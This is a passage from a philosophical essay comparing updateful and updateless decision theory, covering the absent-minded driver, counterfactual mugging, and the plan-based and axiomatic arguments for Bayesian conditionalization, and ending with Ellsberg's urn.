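Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is any paradox. On their view, the driver at an exit decides only what to do there and takes his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he gains nothing by departing from his plan. This result depends on counting visits to exits, though. A driver who counted journeys would value continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, and would want to continue for certain.

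The answers compare like this, with each value worked out from the bar:

| How the driver reasons at an exit | Probability of continuing | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the best policy | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Sets p for both exits, with beliefs held fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Sets p for both exits, with beliefs that follow p | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Counts visits and sets p for this exit only | 2/3 (no reason to depart) | 1.33 |

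Milano and Perea defend their answer with a theorem about bets. Someone offers the driver one bet in the bar and another at each exit, all on whether he ends up somewhere safe (home or the motel). Unless his beliefs at an exit are related to his earlier ones as their updating rule requires, he will accept some set of bets that loses money wherever he ends up. But the theorem is about his beliefs and doesn't require him to continue with probability 0.53. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 can also meet its condition, by giving a probability of 4/5 to ending up safe whenever he is at an exit.

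A commenter on a LessWrong post by Dai, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, explains why 0.53 is wrong. The driver's formula counts a journey past both exits twice, although he receives only one payoff. It would be right for bets that pay out separately at each exit.

Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has a simpler case of the same error. Someone wakes once on Heads and twice on Tails, and at each waking says "Left" or "Right". "Left" earns 5 on Heads, and "Right" earns 2 per waking on Tails. Beforehand, always saying "Left" is worth 2.5 and always saying "Right" is worth 2. But a thirder who reasons evidentially gives Tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to say the same thing at both wakings. This makes "Right" worth 2/3 × 4, or about 2.67, and "Left" only 1/3 × 5, or about 1.67. The agent has counted the extra waking twice, first in the probability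 of Tails and then in the payoff.

Aumann and colleagues avoid the double counting, but Dai points out that if the driver can't randomize, no policy passes their test, even though "always continue" is still the best plan. A driver who plans always to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving looks worth 2 and continuing only 1. A driver who plans always to leave must be at the first exit. In the causal reasoning that *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes, he supposes he could continue just this once, leave at the next exit and get home.

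Aumann and colleagues had said that only wizardry would let the driver control what he does at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that it is just as mysterious for him to treat a change of mind now as no evidence about what he will do in an identical situation later. This is close to the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, and the two sides never settled their disagreement. Yet in their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein call keeping to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They were puzzled by how the driver's reasoning at the exit could be wrong.

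An updateless driver avoids the puzzle by never asking which exit he is at. Dai concedes in the comments that this isn't a very satisfying account of what the driver should believe. An updateful driver can also get the right answer, because if he counts visits and reasons causally, he has no reason to depart from the same policy. So the example counts against particular combinations of beliefs and decision theory, not against updating in general.

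This kind of updateful reasoning can also sometimes deal with predictors. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, much like the driver. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives each possibility a probability of one half. A causal agent then calculates that taking one box is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that hears the coin landed Heads might be Omega's simulation, run because the coin had really landed Tails. Paying is then worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, which equals its value under the prior.

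For this to work, the agent has to care about money that goes to the original even if the agent is the simulation. It also has to believe that the predictor is simulating it, or have some reason to think as if that were true. The paper extends the method to many, but not all, predictors that don't run simulations. In some cases where a tiny change in the agent's policy changes the prediction abruptly, no reasonable beliefs of this sort make causal reasoning agree with the best policy.

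### Are the cases contrived?

Causal decision theorists have long complained that predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, not on how the agent arrives at that behaviour. The hitchhiker problem is fair by this standard because the driver would rescue anyone who was going to pay, whatever their reason. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't have a precise definition of fairness.

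People also disagree about how far the idea extends. Yudkowsky (2016) says in *Updateless decision theories* that a problem is fair to an updateless agent if the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input. For an agent using the updateful version of a related theory, only its behaviour on the inputs it actually received counts. By this narrower standard the counterfactual mugging is unfair, because the prize on Tails depends on the agent's response to Heads. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic, identifies a further premise in Yudkowsky and Soares's case, that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour is measured by how good it is for the agent. Someone who rejects this premise can accept the arithmetic above and still think it irrational to pay.

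Critics also object that nobody ever meets Omega. Proponents answer that people often anticipate each other's reactions in ordinary life. A lender, for example, tries to pick out borrowers who will repay, much as the driver tries to pick out hitchhikers who will pay. Suppose a loan is worth $1,300 to the borrower, repaying it costs $1,100, and a defaulter suffers no consequences. If the lender judges people correctly with probability p, a borrower who would repay gets $200 × p on average, and one who would default gets $1,300 × (1 − p). Repaying is the better policy only if p is above about 0.87. In the hitchhiker case, paying is the better policy even if the driver is much less accurate, because the traveller's life is at stake.

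Real defaulters face lawsuits and bad credit ratings, which give an updateful borrower a reason to repay too. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling someone's decisions to judging them by their reputation. This fairly describes how lenders make forecasts, but when a default can still damage the borrower's reputation, updateful and updateless borrowers will often act alike. To find a case where they differ, we need a lender who judges character well and a borrower whom nobody can punish.

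Negotiation has the same structure. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split $100, and the other can accept or leave them both with nothing. An updateful responder accepts $1, since it is better than nothing. According to Yudkowsky, updateless agents refuse such bad bargains. Suppose a proposer offers $40 to responders they can tell would refuse less, and $1 to everyone else. Refusing anything below $40 then earns more on average than accepting any offer, as long as the proposer recognizes this policy with a probability above 1/40.

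The predictor sometimes has to be far more accurate for refusing a threat to be the better policy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who starts a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000 and hurt the blackmailer too, so the blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. Updateful agents of both kinds pay once the program is running. If the prediction is always right, refusing is the better policy, because refusers never receive the threat. But if the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, both about victims who would pay and about those who would refuse, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $990. Refusing is better only when the accuracy is above about 99.9%, which is a lot to expect of a human blackmailer.

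Cross-branch dependence can arise without special powers of prediction. Consider a press officer who denies false rumours and says "no comment" about true ones. Any journalist who knows this habit can tell which rumours are true. To keep a secret when there is one, the officer must also say "no comment" about false rumours, even when a denial would help. As in the counterfactual mugging, the officer accepts a loss in one branch for the sake of another. Over a long career, an updateful officer would also have reason to do this, to maintain a reputation. But if there is only one rumour and the journalist has already guessed the officer's policy, only an updateless officer would say "no comment" when the rumour is false.

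The absent-minded driver has a real counterpart in organizations. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a 1957 interpretation in which the decision maker is a group of people with the same interests who act at different times. To keep its instructions simple, the organization may have to give the same instruction to people in different situations, just as the driver has a single rule for both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein add that only a model that clearly explained some economic phenomenon would prove that imperfect recall matters in economics, and they don't offer one.

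## Do the arguments for Bayesian updating justify updating, or only planning to update?

The updateful agent refuses to pay Omega because it has conditionalized on Heads. It can defend conditionalizing with several well-known arguments that a rational agent must do so. But these arguments compare ways of updating before the evidence arrives, so they establish only that conditionalizing is the best thing to *plan*. An updateless agent, which also ranks plans in advance, can accept them too. To justify actually updating, the updateful agent needs the further premise that agents should later do what they ought to have planned. If it relies on this premise, it needs to explain why it refuses Omega, since it ought to have planned to pay.

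### Three arguments for conditionalizing

In his 1976 argument, Peter M. Brown judges ways of updating by the decisions they lead to. An *updating rule* takes a prior and a piece of evidence and returns new probabilities. Brown considers an agent that will learn which item on a list is true, where exactly one is. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility according to its new probabilities. The value of an updating rule in a given branch is the utility, in that branch, of the act the rule leads to.

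Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, sets out the proof, which uses the same algebra as the comparison of the two doctors. After learning E, a conditionalizer chooses the act that is best by the probabilities given E. That act is also best by the prior probabilities of the branches where E is true, so no other rule gets more from those branches. Adding up the results for every item on the list gives

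Σ P(w) · U(conditionalizing, w) ≥ Σ P(w) · U(other rule, w),

where the sums now run over all the branches and U is the value of a rule in a branch. By the standards of the prior, then, no rule does better than conditionalizing.

Other rules can do equally well. The doctor in the earlier example gains by treating a patient whenever the probability of illness is above 3/13, or about 23%. Suppose another doctor forgets how rare the illness is and looks only at the test's error rates. This doctor assigns an 82% probability of illness to a patient who tests positive, when conditionalizing gives 33%, and an 11% probability to a patient who tests negative. Both doctors treat the same patients, so the faulty rule is also worth 0.36. It would do worse only for a different decision, such as whether to give a drug that is worth the risk only when illness is more likely than not.

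Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, remove these ties by replacing the utility of acts with a measure of how accurate the agent's *credences*, or degrees of belief, are. The standard version of the argument requires this measure to be *strictly proper*, which means that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to be more accurate than any others.

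Squared error is a simple example. A credence of x in rain gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. For someone who thinks rain has probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is lowest at x = p. Plain distance from the truth, with penalties of 1 − x and x, doesn't have this property. Someone who is 75% sure of rain would expect a penalty of 0.375 for staying at 75% and only 0.25 for moving to 100%, and so would have a reason to become certain without learning anything. The logarithmic score in Dai's urn example is strictly proper, which is why the AI's best predictions there matched the Bayesian ones.

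The person at the window can compare updating rules in this way before looking out. With squared error and the prior used earlier, in which rain has probability 0.4, three possible rules score as follows:

| Rule | Credence in rain, dark sky | Credence in rain, clear sky | Expected penalty under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 75% | 17% | 0.158 |
| Ignore the sky | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
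| Jump to certainty | 100% | 0% | 0.200 |

The proof has the same steps as Brown's, but strict propriety makes conditionalizing strictly better than every rival. Greaves and Wallace have to exclude rules such as "believe whatever is true", which would never get a penalty. Nobody can follow such a rule, because it would require a person to "respond to information that he does not have". They therefore consider only *available* rules, which give the same credences in any two branches where the agent's evidence is the same. A policy has to meet the same condition.

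The philosopher David Lewis argued for conditionalization with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone would accept even though together they are certain to lose money. Suppose the person at the window would have only 60% credence in rain after seeing a dark sky, and a bookmaker knows this. Before the person looks, the bookmaker sells them two tickets. One costs $75 and pays $100 if it rains, with a full refund if the sky is clear. The other costs $6 and pays $15 if the sky is dark. Both prices are fair by the person's prior. If the sky is dark, the bookmaker offers to buy back the rain ticket for $60, which the person now considers fair.

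If the sky is dark, the person loses $15 on the rain ticket and gains $9 on the other, for a net loss of $6. If it is clear, they get the refund and lose the $6 they paid for the other ticket. If they would instead move to 90%, the bookmaker buys the rain ticket from them first and sells it back afterwards, and they again lose $6 either way. A conditionalizer would move to exactly 75% and be safe from such schemes.

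### From the plan to the updating

Brown's argument and the accuracy argument both average over the whole prior. The 0.158 for conditionalizing includes what happens under a clear sky, even for a person who later sees a dark one. Lewis's argument doesn't need an average, because the loss occurs in every branch. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) don't need one either. In *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, they show that anyone who plans not to conditionalize could have had a different prior and plan with a higher combined accuracy in every branch. But all these arguments compare policies over the branches still open before the evidence comes in.

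Someone who has just seen a dark sky could therefore agree with every step of the proof and still ask why it matters now. Topey, in *Best Laid Plans*, calls the missing premise *Follow-Through*: an agent required to plan to update by some rule on receiving certain evidence is also required to update by that rule when the evidence arrives. Topey credits the point to a 2016 book by Pettigrew and notes that Greaves and Wallace don't make the premise explicit. Without it, their proof shows only that the agent should *expect*, beforehand, that conditionalizing will be the most accurate response.

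It isn't obvious that an agent should still defer to its earlier credences about how to respond once the evidence arrives. As Topey explains, the agent then learns that those credences were defective, since they took no account of something it now knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) likewise distinguishes the requirement to plan to conditionalize from the requirement to do it. *Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina 2023) extends the point to Lewis and calls the arguments "plan-based". On this reading, a Dutch book shows that a plan is bad, and a further principle is needed to require people to carry out the good one.

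A separate reason to be careful with Lewis's argument is that a similar Dutch book supports *Reflection*, the principle that if you suppose you will later have a credence of n in something, your credence in it now should also be n. Suppose someone knows that after a few drinks tonight they will be 90% sure they are fit to drive, but now thinks there is only a 10% chance they will be. This afternoon, a bookmaker could buy from them for $10 a ticket that pays $100 if they are fit to drive tonight, then sell it back after the drinks for $90. They would be certain to lose $80, even though it is sensible for them to distrust their future judgment.

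Briggs proposed a test to separate Dutch books that reveal real incoherence from those that don't. The test is supposed to support the Dutch book argument for conditionalization but not the one for Reflection. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test demands too much coherence and misjudges some cases of self-doubt. If no such test works, a guaranteed loss over time doesn't by itself show that anyone was irrational.

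Zendejas Medina uses an imaginary conversation to defend the idea that people should keep to their plans. Someone says on Monday that a raincoat is the better choice if it rains, then brings an umbrella on Tuesday. Asked why, they say they changed their mind when they found out it was going to rain. This explanation is bizarre, because the plan was already about what to do if it rained.

Zendejas Medina adds that a person can learn too much to be bound by a plan. If I plan to sell my lottery ticket to anyone who offers $100, and then learn both that someone is offering $100 and that the ticket has won, I should obviously keep it. So he holds that a person should stick to a plan when they learn its condition and nothing more. He admits he has no argument against someone who doubts even this, and relies on its plausibility.

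### Why refuse to pay?

Suppose an agent knows Omega's rules before the coin lands. Planning to pay on Heads is better than planning to refuse, judged by the agent's prior. If follow-through applies to acts as well as beliefs, an agent that ought to plan to pay ought to pay. An updateful agent that uses follow-through to justify conditionalizing on Heads, and then refuses to pay, must explain why it should follow its plans about what to believe but not its plans about what to do.

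Some tempting answers don't work. The agent could say that it never made a plan, since in Nesov's version it hears about the game only after the toss. But the person at the window may never have made a plan either, and conditionalization is supposed to apply to them anyway. The agent also can't compare itself to the owner of the winning lottery ticket, because the plan to pay covers exactly the case where the coin landed Heads and Omega is asking. Finally, the agent could say that the news of Heads has made its prior out of date. But that is Topey's reason for doubting follow-through about beliefs, so an agent that gives this answer can no longer use the plan-based arguments for updating.

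An updateful agent could also deny that it ought to plan to pay. It knows it will refuse once it hears Heads, so Omega will predict a refusal whatever the agent plans beforehand. A parallel view about beliefs is that one should choose the plan that it is best to *make*, given that one might not follow it. For example, a person who is always late might plan to leave at 10:00 so that they get out by 10:15.

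Topey argues that this makes no difference once we settle which rules are available to the agent, meaning those it can be sure of following if it commits to them. Greaves and Wallace consider an idealized agent that can follow any rule that depends only on its evidence. If the agent facing Omega is equally capable, it can also commit to paying. The updateful agent could rule out this plan only by supposing that it can commit to any way of forming beliefs but not to paying $100.

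A better reply is based on where the benefits of a plan lie. Zendejas Medina derives his version of follow-through from two principles. Under *Implementation*, an agent carries out its preferred plan for a condition if its evidence entails that the condition holds. Under *Irrelevance*, an agent's preferences among plans for a condition stay the same unless it learns something that rules out a branch where the condition holds. The rationale is that otherwise it has learned nothing about what might happen if the condition is true.

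This makes sense for raincoats, because a plan for rain makes a difference only when it rains. But the plan to pay on Heads makes money only on Tails, so learning that the coin landed Heads rules out every branch in which the plan is profitable. An updateful agent can therefore restrict follow-through to plans that make a difference only when their conditions hold. The plans in Brown's proof and in the accuracy argument meet this requirement and the plan to pay doesn't, so the agent can conditionalize and refuse Omega without contradicting itself.

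The restriction is reasonable, but it changes what the arguments accomplish. If only the dark-sky branches matter to a plan for dark skies, the best plan is the act or belief that does best by the prior probabilities conditional on a dark sky. The restricted premise therefore requires the agent to choose by those conditional probabilities once it sees the dark sky. This isn't quite conditionalization, which is about what to believe, but it is close. Zendejas Medina uses a bet to extend the argument to belief. Someone who would become 60% confident of rain on seeing a dark sky would then see no gain in paying $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Beforehand, they would have valued the plan to buy it under a dark sky at $15 more than the plan to decline, given a dark sky. Their preference has changed although all they learned was that the sky is dark.

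Other philosophers argue for updating without appealing to plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew have the agent choose its new credences after the evidence arrives, by maximizing expected accuracy over only the branches where the evidence is true. Dmitri Gallow keeps all the branches but gives every set of credences the same neutral score wherever the evidence is false. With a strictly proper measure of accuracy, both methods lead to conditionalization. Neither needs follow-through, so an agent that rejects follow-through still has arguments for updating. But both methods assume that branches the evidence has ruled out should no longer make a difference, which is what updateful and updateless agents disagree about.

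An updateless agent can accept unrestricted follow-through without contradicting Brown's theorem, which holds when the utility of an act depends only on the act and the branch. The mugging doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply. If we rank updating rules by their prior expected utility anyway, conditionalizing does worse than a rule that ignores Omega's report. An agent that kept its credence in Heads at one half would include the prize on Tails when calculating expected utility, and so would pay.

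The updateless agent has no better argument for follow-through than Zendejas Medina does. The raincoat conversation makes the premise attractive in a case where keeping to the plan is also the best thing to do given the rain. The conversation gives little support to keeping to a plan that is now certain to lose $100. The restricted premise therefore seems better supported by intuition, though it leaves little role for comparing whole policies. The unrestricted premise makes full use of that comparison, but it needs a separate defence, and someone who thinks that rationality concerns only one moment at a time will reject it outright.

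### Agents unsure what they have learned

Plan-based arguments face a different problem when an agent can't tell exactly what its evidence is. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that Greaves and Wallace's result assumes that exactly one of the propositions the agent might learn is true, and that the agent is certain that whatever it learns will be true. Together, these assumptions make "E is true" equivalent to "I learn E". When they fail, the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on the proposition *that one has learned E*, rather than on E.

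Zendejas Medina uses a sceptical example to show how the two can differ. You are about to open your eyes. You may see your hand, a demon may trick you into seeming to see one, or you may see no hand. Some philosophers, called externalists, think that your evidence depends on which of these happens. On their view, you learn that you have a hand if you really see it, but only that you seem to see one if the demon deceives you.

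Suppose the prior probabilities are 90% for a real hand, 5% for the demon and 5% for no hand. If the demon deceives you and you conditionalize on seeming to see a hand, your credence that you have one is 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. But the demon case is the only one in which you learn only that you seem to see a hand. A plan to be certain of deception on learning just that would therefore be perfectly accurate, and Schoenfield's rule yields this plan. More generally, Schoenfield shows that if rational updating means maximizing expected accuracy, then anyone who learns something must be certain that they have learned it.

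Zendejas Medina replies that even if this is the most accurate plan, the person deceived by the demon doesn't have to carry it out. A poker player may rightly plan to raise if they have the best cards at the table. But if they have the best cards and can't tell, because everyone else is betting confidently, they don't have to raise. Similarly, the deceived person satisfies the condition "I have learned only that I seem to see a hand" without having learned that they satisfy it. They have learned that they seem to see a hand, and the best plan for when they seem to see a hand is to conditionalize on that. Zendejas Medina therefore supports conditionalization in these cases too, by changing which plans a person must follow through on.

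The same theorem about accuracy is therefore compatible with two rules for updating, and the choice between them depends on how one defines following through on a plan. This difficulty doesn't arise in Dai's set-up for an updateless AI, because the AI's policy responds only to its input string. If the string is the same whether or not there is a demon, the AI must respond the same way in both cases, and its best response for accuracy is a credence of 95%. If the strings differ, its best policy is to announce the deception when it receives the demon's string. It doesn't need any further knowledge of which string it has received, because running the algorithm on that string produces the output.

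### Beliefs that change the facts

The accuracy argument also assumes that an agent's beliefs don't affect what is true. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* gives an example in which they do. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your confidence that you'll manage it. Before you heard this, your credence that you would succeed, conditional on this being true, was 50%. Conditionalization therefore requires your credence to be 50% now.

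If you adopt credence x, you succeed with probability x, so your expected squared error is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

Your expected inaccuracy is highest, at 0.25, when your credence x in success is 0.5. It is zero when you are certain of success (x = 1) or of failure (x = 0). Causal and evidential reasoning agree about this, because your credence both causes and indicates your chance of success.

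Greaves and Wallace's formula gives a different answer because it weights the branches by fixed probabilities. If success has a probability of 0.5 whatever you believe, the expected penalty of credence x is 0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x², which is lowest at x = 0.5. The formula gives certainty of success a penalty of 0.5, although anyone certain of success would succeed and get no penalty. Carr concludes that the quantity in the proof isn't the accuracy you should expect from *having* those credences.

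This is the same failure as in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the chance of reaching the city depends on what the traveller would do there. In a 2013 example by Hilary Greaves, the agent also has to accept a loss in one place to gain more in another. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Some others, say ten, are waiting in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she is certain that the visible child is there, each of the ten comes out with a chance of one half. If she is certain that it isn't there, they all come out. Believing the truth leaves her with an expected squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 over the ten other children. Denying it gives her a squared error of 1 on the visible child but lets her predict the other ten perfectly.

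Few people would think Emily should stop believing in the child she can see, but philosophers disagree more about the handstand. According to Carr, Greaves accepts that only the extreme credences are rational in such a case, while Carr thinks a credence of 50% is fine. Michael Caie has argued from other cases of dependence that it can even be rational for a person's credences to break the laws of probability. Carr instead takes these cases to show that rational belief isn't a matter of producing as much accuracy as possible.

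This suggests another answer to why plans should govern belief and action differently. Perhaps a belief should fit the world as it is, whereas an act is supposed to change the world, so Emily shouldn't trade one accurate belief for ten others even though an agent may trade $100 for a larger prize. But if this is right, it counts against the updateful agent, because it explains why someone might refuse to trade beliefs, while the mugging involves a trade in money.

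The answer also weakens the accuracy argument, which was appealing because it seemed to show that conditionalizing is a good way to end up with accurate beliefs. Carr prefers to keep conditionalization and the formula with fixed probabilities, but concedes that this means giving up that claim, and that the formula itself therefore needs a new justification.

### Is conditionalization a plan at all?

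Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, questions the starting point of the plan-based arguments. Before receiving the evidence, someone who conditionalizes is usually said to have a plan. Horowitz argues that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good *disposition*.

People normally judge a plan by considering what will happen if they carry it out. Suppose you plan to believe that a friend's new pet is green if it turns out to be a lizard. You will carry out this plan only if you *learn* that the pet is a lizard, so you should ask how likely it is to be green given that you learn this, which leads to Schoenfield's rule. You should also take into account that you will have formed the belief that it is green. Finally, if the plan is the rational one, you should assume that your belief will be rational, even if by then you have evidence that it isn't. Each step adds information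 about the situation in which you carry out the plan, and conditionalization uses none of it.

Horowitz illustrates the consequence with a variant of the pet example. The friend is choosing between a red salamander and a spotted one, likes them equally, and enjoys making your beliefs come true. If you become certain that the pet is red, the friend buys the red one. If you stay neutral, the friend tosses a coin. If you learn only that the pet is a salamander, the reasonable credence in red seems to be 50%. But planning to be certain that it is red is a better *plan* than planning to have 50% credence, because the certainty would be perfectly accurate.

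Horowitz evaluates dispositions to update by comparing two people, Connie and Donnie, who both think lizards are likely to be green. On learning that a pet is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, while Donnie is disposed to conclude that it is blue. Connie's disposition makes sense given her own beliefs, but Donnie's doesn't make sense given his. A third person, Super-Connie, takes account of everything that will be true when she updates, and so is more accurate than Connie. Horowitz still prefers Connie's disposition, on the grounds that a rational person should respond only to what they have learned.

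Horowitz's view is close to Zendejas Medina's, as Horowitz acknowledges, but it describes the poker player's rational response as a disposition instead of a plan the player must carry out. The view doesn't rely on follow-through, so an updateful agent could adopt it and avoid the question of why plans should bind belief and not action. But Horowitz leaves the details of how to assess dispositions for later work. If we judge them by their expected results under the prior, the disposition to pay does better, because Omega rewards agents for having it. An updateful agent must instead judge a response only by whether it makes sense given what the agent has learned. By that standard it can defend both conditionalizing and refusing to pay, but not as the policy with the best expected results.

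## Which principle does an agent give up by keeping to its original plan?

Economists derive Bayes's rule from two axioms, dynamic consistency and consequentialism, about how an agent's preferences before it learns something should fit with its preferences afterward. This derivation doesn't need accuracy scores or Dutch books. An updateful agent satisfies both axioms even when it refuses to pay Omega, while an updateless agent that pays has given up consequentialism.

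### Bayes's rule from preferences

In this framework, an *act* is a list of outcomes, one for each branch, and an *event* is a set of branches, such as all those with a dark sky. The agent ranks acts before it learns anything and again after it learns that an event E has occurred.

*Consequentialism*, in this context, is an axiom rather than the ethical theory of that name. It says that once an agent learns that an event E has occurred, its preferences must not depend on what would have happened otherwise. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, splits the axiom into two requirements. If two acts have the same outcome in every state in E, the agent must be indifferent between them once it has learned E. Its preferences at that point must also not depend on which act it chose earlier. An agent that meets both requirements can decide as if the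 problem had begun when it learned E.

*Dynamic consistency*, in its usual form, requires that if two acts have the same outcomes wherever E is false, the agent must rank them the same way after learning E as it did before.

The example of the person at the window shows how these axioms lead to Bayes's rule. The person's prior gives 0.3 to a dark sky with rain and 0.1 to a dark sky without it. Ticket A pays $100 if the sky is dark and it rains. Ticket B pays $70 if the sky is dark, whether or not it rains. Neither pays anything under a clear sky. Beforehand, A is worth 0.3 × $100 = $30 and B is worth 0.4 × $70 = $28, so the person prefers A. Because the tickets pay the same under a clear sky, dynamic consistency requires the person to still prefer A after seeing a dark sky. B is then worth $70 for certain, so their credence in rain must be above 70%. If B pays $80 instead, it is worth $32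 beforehand, and the same reasoning puts the credence below 80%. Moving B's payment closer to $75 from either side rules out every credence except 75%, the credence that conditionalization gives.

The tickets were chosen to agree under a clear sky, and most acts don't. Consequentialism covers the rest. Once the person has seen a dark sky, we can replace the clear-sky outcomes of any two acts f and g with a common outcome, and the person's ranking of them must stay the same. The altered acts now agree outside E, so dynamic consistency requires the ranking to match the one under the prior. There, the common outcome adds the same amount to both sides and cancels. The person must therefore prefer f to g after learning E exactly when

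Σ P(w) · u(f(w)) > Σ P(w) · u(g(w)),

where both sums run only over the branches in E. Dividing both sides by P(E) turns them into expected utilities after conditionalizing. Brown's argument left room for a doctor with a faulty rule who happened to treat the right patients. This one doesn't, because the axioms apply to every bet that anyone could offer.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) prove a version of this result in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility with the same utility function before and after learning, and show that Bayes's rule is then the only dynamically consistent way to update that doesn't depend on which options were available.

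The two axioms can also help justify expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage based the theory partly on the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same outcomes outside E, changing those shared outcomes shouldn't affect which act is better. Anyone who accepts both axioms for every event has to accept this principle. Consequentialism implies that changing the shared outcomes can't affect how the agent ranks the acts after learning E, and dynamic consistency requires the same ranking beforehand. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) uses axioms of this kind to derive expected utility and Bayesian updating together. An earlier paper, *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton 1993), drops the sure-thing principle but keeps Savage's other axioms, both before and after learning, and adds a strong form of dynamic consistency.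 Hanany and Klibanoff explain that these assumptions already force the agent to act on a single probability distribution.

### Why the updateful agent breaks neither axiom

In the counterfactual mugging, before the updateful agent learns how the coin landed, it prefers paying to refusing. Once it learns Heads, it prefers refusing. This reversal doesn't violate the dynamic consistency axiom, though it looks like a textbook violation, because the axiom only covers acts that agree outside the learned event, and paying and refusing differ by $1,000 on Tails.

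An act that would test the agent's consistency, but that Omega doesn't offer, is to keep the $100 on Heads and still collect the prize on Tails. This act has the same outcome as paying if the coin lands Tails. Both before and after the toss, the updateful agent prefers it to paying, as the axiom requires.

Economists have a good reason to restrict the axiom in this way. Hanany and Klibanoff give the example of someone dividing a fixed budget among bets on different events. Suppose a gambler sensibly puts $50 on Heads and $50 on Tails. If the coin lands Heads, the gambler would have done better with all $100 on Heads, but that doesn't make the original split inconsistent. An updateful agent could say that its change of mind about Omega isn't a sign of inconsistency either, because everyone would like to have more in the branch that turned out to be real.

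The comparison isn't perfect, because the gambler can't move the money after the toss, whereas the agent can still refuse. The restriction fits problems in which nothing the agent does after learning E affects what happens outside E. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) state this assumption in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* when they set up the later choice. Under this assumption, a plan can go wrong only inside E, so it is enough to compare acts that agree outside E. In the mugging, the agent's answer on Heads also determines the answer that Omega predicts on Tails, so the assumption fails and the restricted axiom no longer captures the idea behind it.

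Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency in words as respecting the best contingent plan when the contingency arises. This requirement is stronger than the axiom. An updateful agent violates it by refusing to pay, since paying was part of the best plan. The requirement amounts to follow-through without Zendejas Medina's restriction to plans that make a difference only when their conditions hold. The economists' restriction to acts that agree outside E has much the same effect as his.

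The updateless agent keeps the stronger demand, so it has to drop consequentialism. For example, when it hears Heads, it pays if the prize is $1,000 but refuses if the prize is $50, which is too small to make paying the better policy. In both games, once the coin has landed Heads, the agent either loses $100 or doesn't, yet its choice depends on the size of a prize it now knows it won't get.

The axiom's name is unfortunate here because "consequentialism" also has a broader meaning in philosophy and decision theory. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes a consequentialist in this broader sense as someone who evaluates an act solely by its possible consequences. An updateless agent evaluates policies this way, and it still counts consequences in branches that it has ruled out.

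### The same conflict in an urn

Economists encountered this choice in a puzzle that involves no predictors, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent can bet $100 on its colour.

Suppose the agent has no single prior over the mixture and judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning. This is a simple case of *maxmin expected utility*, the rule that Grünwald and Halpern's agent followed.

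| Bet | Least favourable mixture | Lowest probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | any | 1/3 |
| Black | no black balls | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 60 black balls | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | any | 2/3 |

The agent bets on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Many people make the same choices, and no single probability distribution can explain both. Preferring red to black would mean that red is more likely than black. Adding yellow to both bets adds the same probability to each, so "red or yellow" should be more likely than "black or yellow".

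Now suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it has to settle its bet. If the ball is yellow, its choice makes no difference. If not, both problems become a choice between red and black. The agent planned to bet on red in the problem where yellow doesn't win, and on black in the problem where yellow also wins. Consequentialism requires the same choice in both, because the remaining options are identical once yellow is ruled out. To satisfy it, the agent must abandon one of its plans. Dynamic consistency does apply this time, since the two bets in each problem pay the same if the ball is yellow.

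The usual way to update in this setting is to conditionalize every candidate distribution separately. If the urn has b black balls, the probability of red given "not yellow" is 30/(30 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The lowest probability is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red in both problems and abandons its plan to bet on black.

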